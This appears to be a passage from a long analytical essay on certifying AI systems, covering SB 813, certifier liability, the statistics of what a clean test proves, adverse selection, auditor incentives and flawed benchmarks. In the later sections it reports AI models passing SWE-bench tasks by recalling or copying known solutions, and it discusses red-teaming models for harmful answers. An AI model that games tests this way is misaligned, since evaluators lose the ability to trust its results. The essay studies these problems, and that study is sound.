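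Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. In the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that an audit "has been performed" to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a legal action for harm. Ignoring a standard doesn't by itself create liability. The law states that it is not a state endorsement of any AI system, and that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state agency in charge has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations.

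The word "performed" matters because an audit can go badly. If an auditor told the developer of the triage system that it misjudged elderly patients, and the developer released it unchanged, the injured man's lawyer would want the jury to see the report. So a developer that expects to do badly has a reason not to order an audit, and the law doesn't require one. California's version gives companies that opt in to verification rather little of the "legal clarity" that Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promises them.

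A certificate that is relevant but not conclusive should carry less weight in court than its overall accuracy suggests, because an untrustworthy system injures more people than a trustworthy one. Of the 100 triage systems in the earlier example, about 72 trustworthy ones and seven untrustworthy ones passed the test, so about 91 per cent of the certified systems are trustworthy. If each sorts 100,000 patients a year, the 72 make about 720 dangerous errors in total and the seven make about 700. About half of the patients injured by certified systems are therefore injured by one that should have failed. A judge who took the certificate as proof that the system was within the limit would be wrong in about half of these cases.

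These figures concern the system's error rate, which matters most under strict liability. In a negligence case, the court examines the developer's conduct, so paying for an independent test is some evidence of care, and so is fixing what the test found. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes another state law, AB 316, which since January 2026 has barred businesses from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

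### What the certifier owes the public

Under the first version of SB 813, the only penalty for a certifier that approved a dangerous system was the loss of its designation. An injured person with no claim against the developer would have wanted to sue the certifier. Thousands of women in Europe sued a certifier after the manufacturer of their breast implants collapsed.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants, and the company went into liquidation. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had assessed its quality system and the implants' design documents, which allowed PIP to use the CE marking. TÜV Rheinland visited the premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, but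 PIP knew about each visit in advance and could hide the industrial silicone.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company wasn't using the approved gel. But TÜV's task was mainly to assess how PIP managed quality, and it had not agreed to test the implants. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required.

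In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (case C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take every step necessary to find out. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the final users of devices, but it left national law to decide when those users can claim compensation.

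National courts then reached different results about the same factory and audits, so a woman's prospects against the certifier depended partly on where she sued. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the facts established in the case did not show that TÜV had grounds for suspicion. But in February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, it ruled that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients under German tort law, and returned the case to a lower court. In France, the Court of Cassation overturned a judgment in TÜV's favour in October 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV contested that ruling too.

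The EU court's rule requires a certifier to investigate further once it has grounds for suspicion, but a certifier that checks little is unlikely to find them. The EU has since changed its medical device rules to require notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

Certifiers can reasonably object to paying for every injury. If a firm charges €50,000 to test a triage system and a single patient's claim could exceed that, it will raise its fees, refuse borderline systems or leave the market, and patients may lose good products. A duty to use reasonable care avoids most of this. A certifier would be liable if it ignored a dangerous error, but not just because the system was one of the seven false passes, provided it ran the 1,000 cases properly and reported the result accurately. This liability also counteracts the temptation to please the developer,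 who usually pays the certifier.

American courts have sometimes found such a duty without a special statute. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. The publisher had endorsed the shoes for its own profit, so it owed buyers ordinary care in what it told them. But the woman had relied on the seal when she bought the shoes, while the man in the emergency department has probably never heard of the triage system's certificate, which the hospital relied on. He would have a stronger claim under the reasoning in *Schmitt*, which treats protecting the final user as the purpose of the certifier's work, whether or not the user has seen the certificate.

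Lawmakers are beginning to address AI certifiers directly. Fathom says the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would hold both AI companies and their verifiers accountable for adequately reducing catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their member state takes on the liability. This requirement does not help a harmed patient if the developer assessed the system itself, because there is no outside certifier to sue.

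## How strongly a pass supports the claim that a system is safe

Even a careful certifier can give a hospital little reason to believe that a system is safe. In the triage example, completing 1,000 test cases without a dangerous error is rather weak evidence that the system is within the agreed limit of one such error in 10,000 patients, or ten a year at the hospital.

### What 1,000 clean cases rule out

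If a system errs on a fraction p of patients, and its errors are independent, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of making no errors in n cases. For 1,000 cases, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. Statisticians call this value of p the 95 per cent upper bound. At the hospital, that error rate would mean about 300 dangerous errors a year, thirty times the limit.

Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives almost the same answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this shortcut, known as the rule of three, to a 1983 paper. Under the rule, a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many clean cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a tester needs about 2,995 clean cases to bring the bound below one error in 1,000. For the hospital's limit of one in 10,000,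 the certifier would need almost 30,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a limit of one failure in a billion runs, for which testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure.

Engineers can shorten the test by proving that a program handles some of its inputs correctly, because testers then only have to sample the rest. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, the saving is proportional, so a proof that covered 99 per cent of inputs would cut the three billion runs to about 30 million. A triage developer could do something similar with a fixed rule that sends every patient with chest pain straight to a nurse, since the software then can't put those patients at the back of the queue. If such rules covered half of all patients, the test could be half as long. But nurses would have to see all those patients immediately, which is partly what the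 hospital hoped to avoid.

The upper bound means that a system with an error rate above 0.3 per cent would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent. If nearly every system on the market had an error rate above 0.3 per cent, most of the certified ones could too. To work out how likely it is that its own system's error rate is below 0.3 per cent, the hospital also has to consider how common such low rates are among the systems it might be dealing with.

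### From a pass to a probability

Suppose the only triage systems are the two kinds from the earlier example. The better kind, with an error rate of one in 10,000, passes about 90 per cent of the time, and the worse kind, with a rate of one in 1,000, passes about 37 per cent of the time.

Suppose also that, before the test, the hospital thinks the two kinds are equally likely. Out of 1,000 systems, 500 would then be better and 500 worse. About 452 of the better ones and 184 of the worse ones would pass. So 71 per cent of the 636 certified systems would be better ones.

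Bayes' rule extends this calculation to other starting odds. We multiply the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a pass is for a better system than for a worse one. Here the ratio is 0.905 divided by 0.368, or about 2.5. Even odds become 2.5 to 1, or 71 per cent, as before. If 80 systems in 100 were of the better kind, as in the earlier example, a pass would raise the probability to 91 per cent. If only 20 in 100 were, a pass would raise it to 38 per cent, and the hospital's certified system would still more likely be of the worse kind.

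For a type of product with a long history, a regulator could use the outcomes of earlier applicants to estimate the starting odds that a new one is safe. Nobody has such a record for a new kind of AI system. A hospital deciding whether to use one can instead try several starting odds and see whether its decision changes.

The result also depends on how much the two kinds differ in their error rates. If the worse kind made 20 dangerous errors a year instead of 100, it would pass 82 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio would be only 1.1, so a pass would raise the probability of the better kind from 50 per cent to just over 52. The test is of some use for catching terrible systems, but it can hardly distinguish good systems from mediocre ones.

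A failure is more informative than a pass in this test. The worse kind fails 63 per cent of the time and the better kind less than 10 per cent, so a failure lowers the chance that the hospital has the better kind from 50 per cent to about 13 per cent. In other tests, a pass can be more informative. Kaur compares a clean result with a single harmful answer in a test of 520 prompts, used to judge whether an AI model has a certain harm rate or half of it. If the higher rate is one in 100, the clean result is the stronger evidence, because a model with that rate would probably have produced several harmful answers. The single harmful answer is stronger evidence if the higher rate is one in 1,000.

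### Second attempts and longer tests

Many certification schemes let applicants try again. Suppose a developer whose system fails can resubmit it unchanged, for up to three attempts in total, with a fresh sample of 1,000 cases each time. A system of the better kind will almost certainly pass, but the worse kind now has a 75 per cent chance of passing (1 − 0.632^3). The likelihood ratio drops to 1.3, and a hospital that knows only that the system is certified should put the probability of the better kind at 57 per cent, only slightly above its initial estimate.

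The hospital could learn much more from the number of attempts. If the system passed the first time, the probability that it is safe is still 71 per cent. If it failed once before passing, the probability is 27 per cent, and if it failed twice, only 5 per cent. Printing the number of attempts on the certificate would cost the certifier almost nothing.

A developer may reasonably object that it fixed the system between attempts, so the failures were those of an earlier version. This is often true, and counting failures against a system permanently would discourage developers from fixing it. But a developer that changed nothing could make the same claim. A certifier could ask to see what changed, and use a longer test for resubmitted systems.

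A longer test that still allows no errors, like the 30,000-case one described earlier, rejects many good systems. Even with 10,000 cases, the certifier would refuse 63 per cent of the better kind. The certifier can avoid most of these refusals by allowing up to three errors.

| Test | Better kind passes | Worse kind passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of the better kind after a pass, from even odds |
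|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases, no errors, one attempt | 90% | 37% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 1,000 cases, no errors, up to three attempts | 99.9% | 75% | 1.3 | 57% |
| 10,000 cases, no errors, one attempt | 37% | 0.005% | About 8,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 cases, up to three errors, one attempt | 98% | 1% | About 95 | 99% |

The 10,000-case test with no errors allowed has the best result in the last column. It gives hospitals the most confidence in the systems that pass, but it keeps most of the good ones off the market. The version that allows three errors is much better overall, though a developer may find it hard to explain to the public why a certified system made three dangerous errors in its test.

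### When a pass justifies deployment

Whether 71 per cent is enough depends on what the hospital would do without the software. Suppose its nurses make 28 dangerous errors a year when they sort the patients themselves. The better kind of system would make 10, preventing 18 errors, while the worse kind would make 100, adding 72. Deploying the worse kind would therefore add four times as many errors as deploying the better kind would prevent.

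If q is the probability that the system is of the better kind, the hospital should expect fewer errors with the software only if 18q is greater than 72(1 − q), so q must be above 80 per cent. A pass raises q to 71 per cent, at which the hospital should expect about 36 dangerous errors a year with the certified system, eight more than with its nurses.

The developer has still met the published condition and is entitled to its certificate, and the law allows the hospital to use the system. But using it would be a mistake on the available evidence, even though the system may be good.

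Another hospital might reasonably decide the other way. If its overworked nurses make 50 dangerous errors a year, the better kind of system would prevent 40 and the worse kind would add 50, so the hospital only needs a probability of about 56 per cent that the system is the better kind. The same certificate justifies using the system there. No certifier can make this calculation for every buyer, because it doesn't know how many errors each hospital already makes.

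The first hospital can also test the system on another 540 of its own past cases, chosen at random. If it finds no dangerous error, the probability reaches 80 per cent. A system of the better kind would have about a 95 per cent chance of getting through those cases without a dangerous error.

Kaur gives a general form of the rule. Suppose deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean result justifies deployment only if a safe model is at least L times as likely as an unsafe one to produce it. In Kaur's example, a regulator sets L at 100 and wants to tell a model with a given harm rate from one with half that rate. The regulator needs 915 clean trials if the higher rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. Agreeing on L is the hard part in practice,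 because most of the harm from a delay falls on the developer and most of the harm from a dangerous error falls on patients.

### Where the test cases come from

All these figures assume that the certifier drew the cases at random from the patients the system will be used on. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that testing on such a random sample should be the core of any certificate for AI. They were criticising a draft of the EU's AI Act, which they thought required a lot of documentation but hardly any measurable performance. Doms works for the certification company TÜV Austria, so he has a commercial interest in testing, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on that.

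They say that a valid test needs a precise definition of the system's use, minimum performance requirements derived from the risks, and independent random samples from the defined use. The definition describes how to collect one case at a time, since nobody can write it as an equation, and it must be clear enough for independent people who know the field to understand it the same way. For triage, it might specify which hospitals the patients come from, whether ambulance arrivals count and who types in the symptoms.

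The certifier also has to draw the cases after the developer has finished training the system. A developer that has seen the cases may have fitted the system to them, perhaps without meaning to. Nessler and colleagues count even the engineers' own knowledge of the cases as exposure. Testing on a hospital's past cases has this weakness, because the developer may have trained its system on the same hospital's records. The certifier could avoid this by using patients who arrived after the developer handed over the final version.

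Testing every developer's system on the same 1,000 cases would be cheaper, but Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to think it fairer. Once a fixed set decides who gets a valuable certificate, nobody can rule out that information about it has leaked into some system's training. A developer that learns which patient its system misjudged can correct that one answer and pass next time, with the same error rate on everyone else. So the 57 per cent calculated for three attempts makes a scheme that reuses its cases look better than it is.

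They are equally sceptical of rules about training data. A system trained on a perfectly representative set of patients can still treat some of them badly, because training doesn't give every example the same influence on the result. They would let developers train however they like, then test the resulting system. This seems right about what counts as proof, but an inspector who finds no elderly patients in the training data still learns where to look for errors.

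Random sampling has its own weakness when dangerous cases are rare, because the sample contains few of them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients had heart attacks, and the system recognised all 20. The 95 per cent upper bound on the share of heart attacks it misses is then about 14 per cent. The other 980 patients don't affect this bound, because they had no heart attack for the system to miss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore counts only the cases in which a given critical error could occur.

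Nessler and colleagues allow testers to draw critical cases more often than they occur, if the testers adjust the performance measures to match. For example, the certifier could test the system on 1,000 heart attack patients and lower the bound to 0.3 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident about five conditions at once, it can split the 5 per cent allowance for error equally among them. Each condition then needs about 4,600 clean cases, instead of about 3,000, to show a rate below one in 1,000.

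Errors may also come in clusters. If the certifier takes 25 patients from each of 40 nights, patients from the same night will share a nurse, a flu outbreak or a faulty thermometer. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 cases provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the upper bound to about 1,000 dangerous errors a year and lowers the 71 per cent to 57 per cent, as much as allowing three attempts does.

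### Who applies

Buyers of AI often can't tell a careful developer's product from a careless one's. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compares this to what the economist George Akerlof called a "market for lemons". Buyers who can't recognise quality won't pay extra for it, so developers have little reason to provide it. The paper cites a poll of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73 per cent thought responsible AI companies were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. It proposes independent certification as a remedy.

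TRUSTe, the best-known of the companies that sold privacy seals to websites in the 2000s, is an earlier example of how certification can go wrong. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address and measured how much junk mail arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

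| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |

About 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the others. These figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 0.45, so a visitor who saw the seal should have trusted the site slightly less. The pattern held after Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial. It also held, less strongly, among sites that offered downloads or asked for an email address, which had more opportunities to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

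Economists call it adverse selection when the people most eager for a deal are the ones the other side should least want. A dubious website has more to gain from a seal than a famous shop that everybody already trusts. TRUSTe made it easier for dubious sites to get its seal by relying mainly on what applicants said about themselves. According to Edelman, TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required any change by a member.

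In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants didn't earn a certificate and that every certified site had to make changes first. These statements could both be true without contradicting Edelman, because a certifier can improve the sites that apply and refuse some of the worst, yet still certify a group that is worse than average if the applicants were bad enough to begin with. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe had never promised to check, such as the volume of junk mail. Edelman admits this but thinks visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, which seems likely.

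We can add this effect to the triage example by multiplying two ratios, one for who applies and one for who passes. Suppose certification is voluntary and developers of the worse kind of system are three times as likely to apply, because the better developers already have good reputations. The ratio for applying is then one third, and multiplying it by the test's ratio of 2.5 gives about 0.8. If the two kinds of system are equally common across the market, a certified system has a 45 per cent probability of being the better kind, even though the certifier ran every test honestly. It is still more likely to be the better kind than a system that failed the test, but less likely than one whose developer never applied.

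Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can last if buyers learn slowly and remember the respectable companies that joined first. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 certified by January 2006 were. He had to assume that the sites hadn't changed in the meantime, so the trend is less certain than the comparison between certified and uncertified sites.

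A rival seal from BBBOnLine, which examined applicants in more detail, did better. Only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, almost the same as for the triage test. But with so few untrustworthy sites, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Detailed checks are slow and few sites had wanted to take part, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

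Cihon and colleagues think failing an assessment should do considerable harm to an applicant's reputation or business, to give applicants a reason to meet the criteria, but that the process shouldn't be so burdensome that good applicants stay away. The prospect of such harm might also discourage developers who expect to fail from applying. If the triage certifier published its refusals, for instance, the developer of a worse system would face a 63 per cent chance of public failure, compared with less than 10 per cent for the developer of a better one. If the law makes the certificate compulsory, every developer that wants to sell has to apply, and most of the problem goes away.

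### Who pays the checker

The best evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from factories. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules.

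Under the new rules, plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The remaining plants kept the old system, and near the end of the experiment the same engineers visited a sample of them without warning the auditors.

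The old system was largely a sham. For particulates, a common air pollutant, auditors reported that 93 per cent of the plants were within the limit, while 59 per cent of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it would have cost to take all the measurements properly, and some auditors evidently hadn't taken them.

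The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more pollution under the new ones, so the change wasn't due to better auditors joining the scheme alone. The plants also reduced their pollution somewhat, and the dirtiest improved most.

We can turn these results into likelihood ratios if we assume that auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit. On that assumption, under the old rules they passed about 65 per cent of the readings that were over the limit, which gives a ratio of about 1.5. Under the new rules they passed about 14 per cent, which gives a ratio of about 7. Starting from even odds, a reported pass would have raised the probability of compliance to 61 per cent under the old rules and 88 per cent under the new. These are upper estimates, because both ratios would be lower if auditors failed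 any readings that were within the limit.

A less corrupt triage certifier could still do damage. If it quietly turned half of the failures into passes, the 71 per cent would fall to 58. A developer can get much the same result from honest certifiers by paying three of them to test the system separately and showing hospitals only the certificate it likes. The developer then has three attempts and can hide any failures. A public register of every test that developers commission would make this much harder.

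Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so their experiment can't show which rule mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay change helped, but they hadn't randomised its timing. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

Two honest engineers who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get broadly similar readings. But if two honest laboratories each test a triage system of the worse kind on their own 1,000 cases, they will disagree 46 per cent of the time about whether it passes, just by chance. A rule that docked a laboratory's pay for disagreeing would therefore punish honest work. It would be better for the second laboratory to rerun the system on the first one's cases, which would expose invented results, and to test new cases separately. Relatedly, Cihon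 and colleagues say that assessors should gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents.

### Why general-purpose AI is harder to test

A general-purpose model that answers questions, writes code and drafts letters has no well-defined set of future cases to sample, such as the next 100,000 patients. Nessler and colleagues think a certifier could still test it on a sample of typical opening requests. But users who dislike an answer can rephrase the question until they get what they want, so a random sample of requests can't predict what a determined user will eventually get the model to produce.

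Developers' current tests don't resemble a random sample of ordinary requests. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, the prompts in the collections scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The collections may still resemble what real attackers type, but Kaur knows of no large public record of real attacks to compare them with. A clean result on these prompts doesn't establish an upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary use unless someone can show how the two are related.

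It is also harder to say what counts as one trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. The company tested 328 prompts, and four produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. From this we can estimate that between 0.33 and 3.1 per cent of similar prompts would do so. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of the responses were harmful. Users would want that number because they receive individual responses.

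The harms people fear most from such models may be very rare, but the number of requests is huge. If a model gives a seriously harmful answer to one request in 100,000, a service that handles ten million requests a day will produce 100 such answers daily. The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, and a model with this harm rate would answer all of them without serious harm about 98 per cent of the time. Even this figure assumes that the model behaves the same way under test as in use and that no test items are faulty.

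The model may also change soon after the test. Nessler and colleagues designed their approach for systems that developers leave unchanged after testing. Any update can make a system better or worse at what the test measured, and only a new test can show which. A certifier could perhaps afford to retest a triage system after each monthly update, but repeating every test for a general-purpose model would cost far more because it has so many uses. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that a test before release examines only the model, while the consequences also depend on the safeguards around it and on who uses it.

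For rare harms, Kaur recommends using testers who are better at telling safe models from unsafe ones, rather than more prompts. Suppose a team of expert attackers can get a harmful answer out of an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time, but out of an acceptable one only 10 per cent of the time. A single failed attempt by this team has a likelihood ratio of nine in the model's favour, which is much stronger evidence than a pass in the triage test. A more aggressive team that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones is far less useful, because even five failed campaigns would have a combined ratio of only 7.6. So if a developer reports only how often its attackers succeed against unsafe models, readers can't tell how strongly a pass supports safety without also knowing how often those attackers succeed against acceptable ones.

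These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. Testers need to measure how often they can break a reference model they know is unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. Testers also have to count trials honestly. An expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the previous answer, has run one trial, not 100. If even skilled attackers can't provide enough evidence about some rare harm, Kaur says the developer should say so openly and name the other evidence it is relying on.

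## How rules and criteria come apart from trustworthiness

A longer test reduces sampling error but doesn't fix other mistakes. The certifier may still count the wrong kind of error, mark correct answers as wrong, or test software that will behave differently in the hospital.

### Why follow a rule that sometimes gives the wrong answer

Using a rule at all leads to some mistakes. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) treats a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose. In his example, a law sets the minimum driving age at 16 because only responsible people should drive. Age is a rough guide to responsibility, so the law bars some careful 15-year-olds from driving and allows some reckless 17-year-olds to drive. Similarly, a restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog but, read literally, allows a bear.

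The triage test has the same structure. Its purpose is to keep hospitals from using systems that often misjudge patients, and handling 1,000 cases without an error is a rough sign that a system does not. Schauer adds that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail to serve it in a situation its writers did not imagine.

On Schauer's account, people treat a generalisation as a rule only if they follow it even where it fails to serve its purpose. An inspector who sets it aside whenever it seems to give a bad answer is treating it as a rule of thumb. DeCew notes in a review that Schauer doesn't consider rules defective just because they fit their purpose imperfectly. A bad result raises the question of whether to keep or revise the rule.

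Schauer's main reason for following such rules is that officials make mistakes too. A judge who departs from the rule whenever the result looks unjust will sometimes be wrong about what is just. If following the rule produces six mistakes in 1,000 decisions and judging each case on its merits produces ten, it is better to follow the rule, even though each of the six looks avoidable on its own.

He also thinks rules determine who has the power to decide what. Even if a police officer is right that secretly recording a particular suspect without a court order would do more good than harm, we may not want police officers to have the authority to make that exception. This gives a triage inspector who doubts the published test another reason to leave any change to the regulator.

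Predictability is probably the first reason most people would give for using fixed criteria. Developers rely on published criteria when they build their products, so Schauer's view that the virtues of predictability are "often overstated" seems too dismissive for certification. But even a useless criterion can be predictable, so we also have to ask how often a criterion leads to the wrong decision, and why.

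Before a triage system is used on patients, someone writes a criterion, a certifier turns it into a test, and a hospital decides how to use the tested system. An error at any of these steps can make the system seem more or less trustworthy than it is.

| Where the mismatch arises | How an unsafe triage system could pass | How a safe one could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Between trustworthiness and the written criterion | The criterion ignores false alarms, and the system calls almost everyone urgent | The criterion demands a firm ranking for every patient, and the system asks a nurse to look when it is unsure |
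| Between the criterion and the test | The developer trained the system on the test cases | The answer key repeats a doctor's mistake that the system avoided |
| Between the test and the system in use | An update after the test made the system worse | The test records lacked details that nurses at the hospital always enter |

### A criterion that measures the wrong thing

A regulator cannot observe how a system will treat next year's patients, so it has to choose a criterion it can measure now. Suppose the criterion counts only one dangerous error, sending an urgent patient to the back of the queue. A developer can reduce these errors by making the system label more patients urgent, until it gives that label to 200 of the hospital's roughly 270 daily patients. The system then passes because it no longer sends heart attack patients to the back, but patients are no safer, since each heart attack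 patient now waits among 200 people with the same label.

This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Before the regulator announces its criterion, the triage systems that rarely overlook an emergency may well be the best ones overall. Afterwards, every developer can easily reduce the rate of missed emergencies, and that rate becomes a worse guide to quality. A regulator that chose its criterion by studying older systems will therefore overestimate how well the criterion works.

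Some criteria were poor before anyone tried to exploit them. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that engagement, the time and attention that people give to social media, was never a good measure of users' wellbeing, even before companies pursued it. If developers have learned to exploit a criterion, a regulator can add to it, for example by limiting the share of patients that a system may call urgent, but a criterion that never had much to do with safety needs to be replaced.

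Criteria about a developer's procedures are a common source of false passes. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, notes that an organisation can comply with ISO's standards and still deploy an unsafe system. Procedural criteria can also cause false refusals when a small team builds a safe system but keeps poor records.

Drug manufacturing provides a good argument for criteria about procedures, however. Depp's *Certified Uncertain* cites the US Food and Drug Administration's principle that manufacturers have to build quality into a drug and can't add it by testing the finished product. Testing a sample of pills can't reveal every variation in temperature, ingredients or workers' habits, so manufacturers must also control and validate their production process. Similarly, the developer of a triage system may prevent errors that no test case would have revealed by investigating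 every complaint. Criteria about procedures are most useful alongside a test of results.

Saparning proposes replacing procedural criteria with five scores from 0 to 100 for each use of an AI system. The scores would measure risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and the quality of the system's records. A computer would approve the system only if all five scores reached a threshold set for that country and use, so a good score for records couldn't make up for a poor one for control. For the most dangerous uses, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

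This would be very predictable for applicants, but it moves the difficult judgments into the scores. The score for third parties alone covers discrimination, lost jobs and geopolitical effects, and somebody has to decide how to weigh these against each other. The formula also accidentally illustrates Schauer's point about rules. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, and approval requires every score to be high enough, so the rule, read literally, favours dangerous systems. He presumably means a high score to indicate low risk, and any human reader will make that correction, but he wants computers to apply the rule.

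### A test that doesn't match its criterion

A certifier can choose a good criterion and still test for it badly. The best-documented recent examples come from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. No law requires a good benchmark score before a company can sell a model, but OpenAI uses benchmark results in its own decisions about safety and deployment.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software. A model receives the program's code and a description of a fault, then writes a correction without seeing the tests used to judge it. The criterion is whether the correction fixes the fault. OpenAI chose the 500 problems from 1,699 candidates in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each candidate to check the tests.

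OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's second check of the benchmark. At least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests accepted a correction only if it contained a function called "get_annotation", a name the description didn't mention. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault, but the tests also required corrections for two others. Models therefore failed even when they had done what the description specified.

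The audit was bound to find mostly false refusals, because it covered only problems that a model had trouble solving and didn't look for tests that were too easy to pass. The flawed problems amount to about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. A triage regulator that reviews only appeals from rejected developers would get a similarly one-sided picture, so it should also recheck a random sample of the systems that passed.

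OpenAI did find false passes, because a model could pass a faulty test if it had already seen the answer. The problems and their solutions are public, and companies train models on public code. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce an original solution, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

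OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit, which found that between 15 and 24 per cent of the cases were unsolvable. The wide spread of these estimates suggests that even experienced engineers find it hard to agree on whether a test is fair.

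This time the audit also found tests that checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all the tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks were broken, as the agents concluded, a model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 72.6 per cent. The best model scored 80.3 per cent, so it must have passed some of the broken tasks. Copying may be one reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

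Whether a faulty test makes a model look safer depends on what the examiner is testing for. If a hospital wants a model that can write software, a test that rejects correct work leads to a false refusal. But when regulators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network, failure counts in the model's favour. A test that rejected successful attacks because the model used an unexpected method would therefore give a dangerous model a false pass.

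### A system that behaves differently in use

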